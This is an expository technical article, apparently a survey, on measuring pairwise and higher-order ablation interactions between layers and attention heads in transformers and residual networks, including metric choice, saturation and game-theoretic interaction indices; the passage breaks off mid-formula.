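# Pairwise ablation interactions between layers and heads in transformers and residual networks

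## Residual networks, ablation and two pictures of a trained model

A pairwise ablation experiment removes two parts of a trained neural network, first one at a time and then together, and compares the damage. If removing part A raises the network's error by 2 percentage points and removing part B raises it by 3, removing both may raise it by 5 points, the sum of the two, but it may also raise it by 12, or by no more than 3. The pairwise interaction of A and B is the joint damage minus the sum of the two single damages. An interaction matrix lists this number for every pair of parts. Engineers run these experiments to find layers that a smaller, faster model can do without, while interpretability researchers use them to study how a trained network reaches its answers.

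Researchers study these interactions to learn what kind of computation training produces. One view is that a trained model is an ensemble of heuristics, many separate rules whose outputs are added together. Another is that it runs an integrated computation, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. If removing two parts together does about as much damage as the sum of removing each alone, that seems to suggest an ensemble, while strong interactions seem to suggest an integrated computation. Testing this interpretation requires first defining "part" and "removing".

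### Networks that add

In an ordinary feed-forward network each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so three layers compute f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). Residual networks, a family of image classifiers, add a bypass around every layer or short group of layers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, write the output of such a residual block as

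yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ₋₁ is the block's input and fᵢ is a short run of convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), batch normalisation (a rescaling step) and a function that sets negative values to zero. The input also travels past fᵢ unchanged, along the skip connection. Deleting fᵢ therefore leaves a route through the network, whereas deleting a layer of a feed-forward network breaks the only one. Veit and colleagues take this further and liken a residual network to an ensemble of shallower ones.

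The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, uses the same addition. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers modifies these vectors, and an unembedding step then converts the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

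Between embedding and unembedding, every layer performs the update

h_next = h + f(h)

where h is the vector at a position (strictly, f also looks at the vectors at earlier positions). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running sum h the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. A component, in what follows, is anything whose output the network adds to that stream. It can be a whole layer or residual block, or one of the two kinds of smaller unit inside a transformer layer.

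The first kind is the attention head, which moves information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over the tokens so far, uses them to mix the information it reads from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A layer has many heads in parallel. Textbooks usually stack the heads' results r₁, r₂, … into one long vector and multiply it by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to cutting the matrix into one slice per head and summing the products, W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …, so each head makes a separate addition to the stream. Without this identity, it would be unclear what removing one head means.

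The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes after the heads. It processes each position separately, applying a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function and then a second matrix multiplication. The values between the two multiplications are its neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is.

Layer normalisation complicates this additive picture. It rescales the stream's vector to a standard size before a component reads it, by a factor that depends on everything in the stream at that point. Removing one component's contribution therefore changes the scale at which later components read all the others. McCormick (2025) separates normalisation from the additive components for this reason, though he judges the change it makes to be minor, and Elhage and colleagues omit it from their equations for simplicity. Treating the effect as minor or omitting it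 is reasonable in a general description, but less so when the quantity of interest is itself a small departure from additivity.

Repeating the update from the first layer to the last makes the final vector equal to the embedding plus the sum of everything the components wrote. Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Loopback Transformer*, write it out in this form. It is easy to read too much into the sum. For two layers it is

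h₂ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀))

and f₁ appears twice, once as a term of its own and once inside the input to f₂. Ouyang and colleagues make the same point about their general expansion: it splits up the values that arise along the network's actual, nonlinear run, and it is not a linear model of the network. So every transformer adds up its components' outputs, whichever picture of its workings is right. The open matter is how much each output depends on the ones before it.

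### What it means to remove a component

A transformer component's output has no null value, so an ablation has to put something in its place (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the general form, which runs the model on input x with the component's output set to some value a, without modifying the rest of the model. The weights and the functions the other components compute stay fixed, but the outputs of later components can change because those components read the altered stream. Ablation therefore removes a component's effect on all later layers as well as its direct contribution to the logits (*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, 2026). The damage c(S) is the rise in loss, or the fall in some other performance measure, after ablating the set S of components in this way.

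The common kinds of ablation differ in the value a.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which removes even the part that is the same on every input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. A head might write much the same vector whatever the text, and later layers might rely on that vector as a constant.

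Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over some set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how this differs from zero ablation by splitting a head's output into a mean and a remainder that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the remainder, so the two methods can rank the same heads differently.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another input. The replacement is a value that the component really produces, but it is not computed from the current text. Experimenters often choose the other input carefully. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The ablation preserves what the prompts share, such as the language and the fact that a location comes next, and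 disturbs only what depends on the landmark.

Skipping a whole layer passes the stream on unchanged (h_next = h) and drops everything the layer would have added. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) remove layers from language models this way in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. In an ordinary transformer, skipping a layer is the same as zeroing all its heads and its MLP at once, so the objection to zeroing also applies to skipping.

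Zeroing a layer's output is equivalent to skipping the layer when the residual connection is a plain sum, which some recent models no longer use. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) use hyper-connections, which run several residual streams side by side and blend them with a mixing matrix at every layer. In these models, zeroing a layer's output leaves the blending in place, while skipping the layer also removes the blending.

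Li and Janson also distinguish two ways a replacement value does harm. It deletes information that later components need, which is the effect experimenters want to measure, and it can also "spoof" those components by inserting false information. For example, if a head normally carries the name "Mary" forward and resampling makes it carry "Alice", later layers lose the correct name and receive a wrong one. Their remedy, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage on average, which keeps spoofing small but does not eliminate it. Since measured damage depends on both the component and the replacement rule, comparing a joint ablation with two single ones makes sense only if all three use the same rule.

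### Many rules or one procedure

Arithmetic gives the clearest examples of the two pictures, because everyone knows what a proper procedure for it looks like.

The prompt 226 − 68 illustrates the ensemble of heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes how the language model Llama3-8B answers such prompts. One MLP neuron activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. The token 158 ends up with the highest logit because many rules each raise it a little, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". The bag still has some internal structure, because certain neurons, which they term indirect heuristics, respond to one of the two numbers and often write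 features for later layers to use instead of directly raising the logits of answers.

Adding 45 and 57 by hand is an example of the integrated computation. The units sum to 12, which leaves 2 and carries 1. The tens sum to 9, and the carry makes that 10, so another 1 carries to the hundreds and the answer is 102. The carry is what Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, calls algorithmic state, an intermediate value computed in one step and used in another. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides addition into similar subtasks. One detects a carry, one detects columns that sum to 9 (which pass on an incoming carry), and others use the carry. In a transformer, an early component would write the carry into the residual stream and a later one would read it. A small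 model in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) works roughly this way. Its first layer attends to the digits to be added, and its second attends to the carry when the sum needs one.

Many cases fall between these two pictures. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit, before the paths combine. In Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers by computing several remainders of the answer. For 6 + 8, it computes the remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. These computations run in parallel, as votes would, but they are parts of one systematic method, which the model also uses for months and days of the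 week. Dalton sees no consensus on whether language models reason abstractly or rely on memorisation and heuristics, and suspects they do both. It seems safest to treat the two pictures as the ends of a scale.

### Why ablation might tell them apart

If a model's output is a sum of independent contributions, removing one component doesn't change the effect of removing another. A transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP nearly fits this description. Elhage and colleagues describe such models as an ensemble in which one part predicts the next token from the current token alone, and each head adds adjustments based on an earlier token. Every head takes the original embeddings as input, and none takes another head's output. Normalisation aside, zeroing two heads therefore changes every logit by exactly the sum of the changes from zeroing each one separately.

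A second layer makes dependence possible. In the two-layer formula above, zeroing the first component removes f₁(h₀) and also alters the second component's output by

f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀)) − f₂(h₀)

which is the part of the second output that depends on the first. Zeroing the second component removes that same part again, along with the rest of f₂. The sum of the two single changes counts it twice; the joint removal counts it once. If the second component ignores what the first wrote, the term is zero and the changes add. That can happen in a real model, since a head reads and writes only a small share of the stream's dimensions and two heads can use entirely different ones.

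Heimersheim and Nanda reduce the dependent cases to two logic gates, AND and OR. Suppose a correct sum is worth 10 points. If the model needs both A and B, as when B uses a carry that A computed, removing either one loses 10 points and removing both still loses 10, half the sum of the single losses. If either is enough, as with a backup head that takes over when the usual head is removed, removing one loses nothing and removing both loses 10. An integrated computation should therefore produce large interactions, negative between components in a chain and positive between components that can replace each other.

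An ensemble should therefore look additive under ablation, and an integrated computation should not. Inferring either picture from the measured interactions is less secure. Two crude rules that handle the same arithmetic problems will interact strongly because each can substitute for the other, even if they aren't part of a larger procedure. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) lists general reasons why the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is present, including the shared stream, layer normalisation and compensation by later components. All of these can also operate in a bag of heuristics. Conversely, two parts of a real procedure will look independent if very few test inputs require both. How well an interaction matrix can distinguish the two pictures depends on how large the measured interactions are and how many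 of them have a more ordinary cause.

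## The pairwise interaction term and the matrix built from it

With the test inputs and the ablation rule fixed, the damage notation c(S) turns the pairwise interaction of components i and j into a formula:

I_ij = c({i,j}) − c({i}) − c({j})

Suppose ablating head i raises the loss by 0.10, ablating head j raises it by 0.04, and ablating both raises it by 0.20. The interaction is 0.20 − 0.10 − 0.04 = +0.06, so the pair is superadditive, meaning that ablating both heads raises the loss by more than the sum of the two individual increases. If ablating both raised the loss by only 0.11, the interaction would be −0.03 and the pair would be subadditive.

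Regrouping the terms gives another way to read the same number:

I_ij = [c({i,j}) − c({j})] − c({i})

The bracket is the extra damage from removing i once j is already gone, so I_ij is how much removing j changes the importance of i. In the example, removing head i causes damage of 0.10 in the intact network and 0.16 without j. Removing head j causes damage of 0.04 in the intact network and 0.10 without i, so both increases are 0.06. This symmetry holds even when influence runs only one way, from an early layer to a late one. We therefore can't tell from the sign and size of I_ij which of the two components reads the other's output.

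Most ablation studies remove one component at a time. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that anyone who stops there assumes the interactions between components are zero.

### Filling in the matrix

The interaction matrix has I_ij in row i and column j. Because the matrix is symmetric, n components give n(n−1)/2 distinct off-diagonal entries. The diagonal entries are not useful. Ablating a component twice is the same as ablating it once, so the formula would return −c({i}).

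GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Its 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and each pair needs its own run over the test inputs, on top of 144 runs for the single heads and one for the intact model. Its 12 layers form only 66 pairs. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, has 22 layers of 32 heads, which form 247,456 pairs of heads. A complete matrix therefore takes little compute for layers, a manageable amount for the heads of small models, and a large amount for the heads of larger models.

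For a group of heads that seem to have the same function, MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that takes less compute: ablating the whole group at once and comparing the damage with the sum of the damages from ablating each head alone. If the two differ, at least some of the heads interact, but the check doesn't identify which ones. If they are equal, either the heads don't interact or their interactions cancel.

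To define the joint damage c({i,j}) under resample ablation, an experimenter must also choose whether the two heads receive their replacement outputs from the same input or from two different ones. If one head carries a first name and the other a surname, a shared source replaces "Ada Lovelace" with "Alan Turing", while separate sources might produce "Alan Curie". MacLeod and colleagues treat the difference between the averages from the two methods as a generalised covariance.

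Su and colleagues summarise many removals in one number, the interaction share, which is the mean absolute difference between the joint damage and the sum of the single damages, divided by the mean absolute joint damage. It is zero if the damages are additive. Because it discards the sign of the difference, a network with many components that back each other up can have the same share as one with many components that work in chains.

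### Both needed, or either enough

The AND and OR gates of the previous section give the following two reference values of I_ij, with damage scaled so that complete loss of the task equals 1.

| Arrangement | c({i}) | c({j}) | c({i,j}) | I_ij |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Either enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each does half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

MacLeod and colleagues illustrate the OR case with a classifier that detects French. Replacing any single word of a long French sentence with an English one doesn't change the classification, but replacing every word does.

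If removing more components never helps the model, the joint damage is at least as large as the larger single damage, so I_ij cannot fall below minus the smaller one. A strongly negative entry therefore requires two components that each matter on their own. A strongly positive entry can occur even when both components look useless if removed one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a sharp version of this by constructing a dormant backup and an irrelevant component with the same activation, output derivative and single-ablation effect in the intact model. No score based on those three quantities can distinguish the two, but removing the component that the backup covers for does.

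Sometimes removing a second component undoes the damage from removing the first. Suppose one component writes a vector into the residual stream and a later one always subtracts the same vector. Removing only the first leaves an unmatched subtraction, removing only the second leaves the vector in the stream, and removing both leaves neither. The damages are 1, 1 and 0, so I_ij is −2. Exclusive-or, the example MacLeod and colleagues give, is similar because changing one input raises or lowers the output depending on the other.

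Averaging over test inputs can also cancel large interactions of opposite sign. If a pair behaves as AND on half the inputs and as OR on the other half, the average damage is 0.5 from ablating either component and 1 from ablating both. The interaction is therefore zero, as it would be if each component independently contributed half of the performance. When an entry in the matrix is small, only the values for individual inputs can distinguish these cases.

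### Three or more components

When three components go at once, the pairwise terms may not account for all of the damage. The general expansion, which Su and colleagues apply to layers, assigns a term μ(S) to every set S:

μ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|R|) c(R), summed over all subsets R of S

Here |S| is the number of components in S, and c(∅) = 0 because ablating nothing costs nothing. For a single component the formula returns its damage, and for a pair it returns I_ij. For three components it gives

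μ({i,j,k}) = c({i,j,k}) − c({i,j}) − c({i,k}) − c({j,k}) + c({i}) + c({j}) + c({k})

This is inclusion–exclusion, the rule for counting the members of overlapping groups without counting anyone twice. The terms of all the subsets of S sum to c(S). Combinatorialists call μ the Möbius transform of c, and game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, after a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi (*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, 2024). Removal is additive exactly when the term of every set with two or more members is zero.

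A small example shows what the pairwise terms leave out. Component A computes the carry in an addition, and either head B or head C alone can pass it on to the answer. The task is worth 10 points.

| Removed | Damage c | Term μ | How the term arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | |
| B | 0 | 0 | |
| C | 0 | 0 | |
| A and B | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10 − 0 |
| A and C | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10 − 0 |
| B and C | 10 | +10 | 10 − 0 − 0 |
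| A, B and C | 10 | −10 | 10 − (10 + 10 + 10) + (10 + 0 + 0) |

The terms add up to 10, the damage from removing all three. Surprisingly, the interaction between A and B is zero, even though B reads what A writes, the kind of dependence that makes up an integrated computation. Removing B does no damage while A is present, because C takes over, and none once A is gone, because B then has nothing to pass on. With C as a backup, the dependence of B on A appears only in the three-way term. The problem is worse with three mutual backups. If any one of B, C and D is enough, all the single damages and pairwise interactions are zero and the entire 10 points are in the three-way term, so a matrix of zeros doesn't rule out a good deal of structure.

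The number of terms doubles with every component added. The 12 heads of one GPT-2 layer have 4,096 subsets, and all 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Su and colleagues limited the count by treating each pair of adjacent layers as one component and removing at most six pairs at a time, but they still had to evaluate about 53,000 pruned models.

Gong and colleagues avoid listing the terms by removing a fixed set of heads and measuring how much the effect of each remaining head changes. They prove that this change equals the sum of all the interaction terms, of any size, that link the head to the removed set. The method needs only two runs per candidate head plus two shared ones, but terms of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. In the example, B's effect is 0 both in the intact network and after A and C are removed, because the +10 interaction between B and C cancels the −10 interaction among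 all three. Gong and colleagues also apply the expansion to the whole vector of logits instead of a single damage score, which preserves the direction of the output's change.

### Why "synergy" can mean opposite things

Damage counts down from the intact network. Cooperative game theory, which supplied much of this mathematics, counts up from an empty team. It starts with a value v(T), what the players in T achieve together, and asks what i and j add to it jointly:

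Δ_ij v(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

The interaction term is positive if the presence of one player raises the contribution of the other (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, *Faith-Shap*, 2022). *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) calls positive values complementarity or synergy and negative values redundancy.

To connect the two conventions, let v(T) be the model's performance when only the components in T are working, and let N be the full set. Then c(S) = v(N) − v(N without S), a quantity that Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, call the dual of v. If T contains every component except i and j, substitution gives

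Δ_ij v(T) = c({i}) + c({j}) − c({i,j}) = −I_ij

Both quantities use the same four measurements, but they have opposite signs. In game theory, a pair of chained steps (I_ij = −1, Δ_ij = +1) is synergistic, and two mutual backups (I_ij = +1, Δ_ij = −1) are redundant. An author who measures damage and uses "synergy" for any joint effect larger than the sum would instead apply the word to the backups. Readers therefore need to know whether the author measured what components contribute when present or the damage from removing them. If v is a loss, where lower is better, the sign flips again.

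The formulas of Grabisch and colleagues imply that the two conventions differ in sign only for sets with an even number of members, so converting a whole expansion means reversing the signs of only those terms. The three-way term in the carry example is −10 under either convention.

Research on input words uses related terms. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes AND interactions, among words that a model needs together, from OR interactions. Its formula for an OR interaction has the same form as the damage expansion above, with masked words in place of ablated components. The paper shows that an OR interaction equals the negative of an AND interaction with "masked" and "unmasked" swapped, a relation that *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also uses. In these terms, I_ij is an OR interaction,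 which fits its value of +1 for backups.

### Shapley interaction indices

I_ij describes two components in a network that is otherwise intact. The same difference can take another value when other components are missing. Heads B and C in the carry example interact at +10 while A is working. With A already removed, their interaction is

c({A,B,C}) − c({A,B}) − c({A,C}) + c({A}) = 10 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 0

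because there is no longer a carry for either of them to pass on.

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average the difference over all such backgrounds. They extend two classic measures of a single player's contribution to a game. Results in Grabisch and colleagues' paper relate both indices to the average of Δ_ij when each of the other components is kept independently with probability p. At p = 1 the rest of the network is intact, and the average is −I_ij. At p = ½ it is the Banzhaf index. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley index.

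With three components, each pair has two backgrounds, and both indices weight them equally. In the damage convention, the interaction between B and C averages (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The interaction between A and B is 0 in the intact network and −10 when C is ablated, because A and B form a plain chain without the backup. Its average is −5, which shows the dependence that was missing from the pairwise matrix.

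In GPT-2 small, the averages for each pair of heads cover about 6 × 10⁴² backgrounds, so they have to be estimated. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) and *TN-SHAP-G* both do this using a simpler function that approximates the original. The weighting of the backgrounds matters more than the amount of computation, though. The Shapley index gives equal weight to every number of surviving components, so the intact background of 142 other heads gets only 1/143 of the total. In a typical Banzhaf background, about 71 of those heads are missing. A language model missing that many heads may barely work, and interactions between two of its heads are poor evidence of how the intact model computes. Such averages are more useful to an engineer who plans to remove half the heads anyway. I_ij seems the better starting point for studying how the trained model reaches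 its answers, provided that someone also checks the higher-order terms.

There is also more than one "Shapley interaction". Tsai and colleagues explain that the standard conditions determine a unique Shapley value for individual players, but not a unique index when extended to groups. Grabisch and Roubens added one condition and arrived at the index described here. Tsai and colleagues instead require the interactions to approximate v as closely as possible, and obtain different numbers.

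### Matrices that only look similar

Several other quantities appear in papers as square heat maps with layers or heads on both axes, and are sometimes called "interaction", but none of them involves a joint ablation.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measure how much skipping one layer changes what a later layer writes. They run a prompt normally, run it again with layer s skipped, and compute for each later layer l

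‖(h_{l+1} − h_l) − (h̄_{l+1} − h̄_l)‖ / ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖

where h is the residual stream in the normal run, h̄ is the stream in the altered run, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The difference h_{l+1} − h_l is what layer l adds to the stream. They take the largest value over all tokens and prompts. The matrix has a direction, since a skipped layer can only affect later ones, and its entries are never negative. It is also much cheaper. For the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, 80 single skips fill the whole table, where an interaction matrix would need 3,160 joint removals. The similar heat maps in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) likewise rest strictly on single skips.

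Csordás and colleagues introduce this experiment as a study of pairwise interactions between layers, and it does show whether one layer's output depends on another's, which I_ij does not. In the previous section's two-layer formula, it measures the size of f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀)) − f₂(h₀) relative to the second layer's normal output. But a large change in a layer's output may not affect the prediction. And two layers can have a large I_ij even when neither layer's output depends on the other's, if either one alone writes enough to make the correct token the top prediction. The layer results from this experiment appear later, alongside the joint removals.

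Similarity matrices require no intervention. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among inputs in one layer with the pattern in another. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), on language models trained on protein sequences, places a CKA matrix next to a plot of layer-skipping effects. High similarity between neighbouring layers is expected in a residual network, because each layer passes on nearly everything it received. It shows that a layer changes the stream's overall arrangement only a little. Ablation is needed to test whether the model could do without that small change, or without two such changes at once.

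Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, define a "head interaction matrix" from weights and gradients. Each entry is the product of two cosine similarities, one between the heads' output matrices and one between the training signals that flow back through them. They use it as a proxy for redundancy among heads, and penalise it during training to reduce false statements by the model. The product is an awkward measure of interaction because two heads with exactly opposite output matrices score +1, the same as two heads with identical ones, since both cosines are then −1.

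Two studies from 2026 derive synergy and redundancy from the statistics of heads in a running model. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, recorded which tokens each head attended to most on 500 examples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Bouchaffra then computed the entropy of these records (how unpredictable they are) for single heads, pairs and triples. The term for a pair is

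H_i + H_j − H_ij

where H_i and H_j are the entropies of the two heads and H_ij is their joint entropy. This is the mutual information, a measure of how much one head's record reveals about the other's, and it can never be negative. The signs need care here too. The general Möbius formula that Bouchaffra prints, applied to entropies, gives minus this quantity, and an additional minus sign appears only in the appendix.

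In the first layer of BERT, almost every pair scored about 6.215, and in the first layer of GPT-2 the pairs ranged from about 5.4 to 6.2. Every triple term was negative, which Bouchaffra interprets as higher-order redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the largest entropy that 500 examples can produce. If every example leaves a unique record in every head, all the pairs will score 6.215 and all the triples −6.215, no matter how different the heads are in what they do. The apparent redundancy may therefore simply come from the sample size. Bouchaffra's ranking of heads was somewhat useful for pruning. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. This result doesn't test the pairwise terms, because it concerns only the ranking of single heads.

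In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used a method from neuroscience to study pairs of heads. They had models write 100-token answers to six kinds of prompt, from grammar correction to creative writing, and recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. For each pair of heads, they then split the information that the two series carry about their own next values. Redundant information is available from either head alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together, much as depth perception needs both eyes. They averaged each head's results over all its partners and compared ranks. Heads in the middle layers, which they call a synergistic core, tended towards synergy, while heads in the early and late layers tended towards redundancy. In Pythia-1B, which has published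 training checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start and emerged during training.

Synergy in this sense is a property of two fluctuating numbers in an undisturbed model. Two heads can rise and fall together because both respond to punctuation, even if neither uses or replaces the other's output. The measure also uses a vector's length and ignores its direction, a simplification that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. As a check, they then ablated heads in order of synergy rank, which changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. These experiments indicate that the highly ranked heads matter. But those heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so the experiments don't separate the effect of synergy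 from the effect of depth. They also don't compare the damage from removing a pair with the damage from removing each of its members alone.

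## When a measured interaction comes from the metric or the ablation

Two components can have a large I_ij even if neither reads the other's output or can perform the other's function. The formula subtracts damages, which depend on the unit of measurement, the value that replaces an ablated output and the choice of prompts. Any of these can create an interaction, hide one or reverse its sign.

### Additivity is relative to a scale

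Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the margin is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's logit. Heads A and B each add 2 to the margin and nothing else affects it, so the intact margin is 4. Removing one head leaves 2, and removing both leaves 0. The damages in logits are therefore 2, 2 and 4, and the interaction is zero.

The usual loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). It is 0.018 at a margin of 4, 0.127 at 2 and 0.693 at 0, which makes the damages 0.109, 0.109 and 0.675. The interaction is now

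I = 0.675 − 0.109 − 0.109 = 0.457

or 68% of the joint damage, for two heads that work entirely independently. The loss curve is nearly flat at large margins and gets steeper as the margin shrinks. Whichever head goes first uses up the model's spare confidence, and the second removal then costs about five times as much as the first.

The next table adds two other common measures and a harder prompt. On this prompt, the rest of the model favours the wrong answer by 3, so the intact margin is only 1. At a margin of 0, the model is right half the time.

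| Measure | Easy prompt: one removed, both removed | I | Hard prompt: one removed, both removed | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2, 4 | 0 | 2, 4 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.109, 0.675 | +0.457 | 1.000, 2.735 | +0.735 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.101, 0.482 | +0.280 | 0.462, 0.684 | −0.241 |
| Accuracy | 0, 0.5 | +0.5 | 1, 1 | −1 |

Each head contributes 2 logits on both prompts. But when the interaction is measured by accuracy, the heads look like partial backups on the easy prompt and like two steps of a chain on the hard one.

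Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, because a component can add a fixed amount to a logit more easily than to a probability. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) argues similarly for log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal the logit difference when there are only two options. Going from 99% to 99.9999% improves the log-probability by only 0.01, although the log-odds rise by 9.2. Removing a component that supplies this increase will therefore barely change the loss until another ablation has lowered the model's confidence.

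The choice of metric also affects where a computation appears to happen. In a study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used a ratio to measure how strongly the effect of one intervention was concentrated on the last token of the subject's name. The ratio was 4.33 with probability as the metric and 1.22 with logit difference.

With a full vocabulary, the loss is ln Σ exp(z_k) − z_correct, where z_k is the logit of token k. If two heads change the logits additively, any interaction in the loss comes from the first term, because the second is linear. To second order, this interaction equals the covariance of the two heads' logit contributions, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Two heads that promote the same plausible tokens therefore look superadditive in the loss, as a head and its backup do, and a helpful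 head paired with a harmful one tends to look subadditive.

Measuring in perplexity also changes the size of an interaction, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. When two increases in loss add, the corresponding perplexity ratios multiply. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed layers 5 and 15 from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. Perplexity rose by 5.1% and 5.4% for the single removals and by 11.8% for both. Adding the single increases gives 10.5%, but if the increases in loss added, perplexity would rise by 10.8% (1.051 × 1.054 = 1.108). The interaction is 11% of the joint damage in perplexity and 8% in loss.

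In the layer removals of Su and colleagues, the non-additivity arises mainly inside the network rather than from the scale of the metric. Removing two nearby groups of layers usually raises the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each group alone. They tested whether the loss curve could explain this and found that the logit changes from joint removals already differed from the summed single changes by 50% to 70%. For groups far apart, the interaction in the loss is close to zero, but the loss curve alone would make it +0.24, so something else must offset that amount. A zero in a loss matrix can therefore be the sum of two effects that cancel.

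### Saturation

The hard prompt gives −1 for accuracy because either removal alone makes the answer wrong, and a model that already answers wrongly cannot become less accurate on that prompt.

The loss has no such ceiling in the two-answer example and keeps rising by about 1 for every logit the margin loses. In real language models the loss still saturates, because the logits stop getting worse. A model that has lost all information about the text may spread its probability widely, and with 50,000 equally likely tokens the loss is ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8. Suppose the intact loss is 3, removing either of two layers raises it to 10, and removing both raises it to 10.8. The damages are 7, 7 and 7.8, so the interaction is 7.8 − (7 + 7) = −6.2.

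Su and colleagues call a group of layers critical if removing it alone more than doubles the perplexity. They attribute the large negative interactions between critical groups to saturation. A chain of dependent steps would give the same sign, so a single matrix entry can't distinguish the two explanations. Looking at the whole row helps, because saturation produces a negative entry between a critical component and every other critical component, whatever they compute, whereas a chain should produce negative entries only with particular partners.

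### Why small removals look additive

The opposite problem is an interaction that is close to zero because neither removal did much. Take two heads in the same layer, and let d_i and d_j be the changes that ablating them makes to the residual stream z. The heads work in parallel, so ablating both changes the stream by d_i + d_j. With L(z) as the loss that follows from stream z,

I_ij = L(z + d_i + d_j) − L(z + d_i) − L(z + d_j) + L(z)

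This subtraction cancels every term that depends on only one displacement, leaving the terms that contain both. For a smooth function, the leading remaining term is d_iᵀ H d_j, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. Shrinking both displacements tenfold shrinks the single damages roughly tenfold and the interaction roughly a hundredfold. In the two-answer example, if each head contributes 0.2 instead of 2 to a margin of 4, the interaction falls from 68% to 10% of the joint damage.

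GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and many contribute little on any given prompt, so removing one is often a small disturbance. Any smooth network would produce a head interaction matrix full of near-zeros under small disturbances, whether or not it is an ensemble. Near-additivity becomes informative when the removals do substantial damage.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved an exact result of this form for one component and the routes around it. For an attention head, those routes are the skip connection and the other heads of its layer. The setting is resample ablation with two prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and δ_B the difference in what arrives by the other routes. Four runs cover the combinations: both clean, both corrupted, and each clean while the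 other is corrupted. The interaction is the first two results minus the last two, and it satisfies

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

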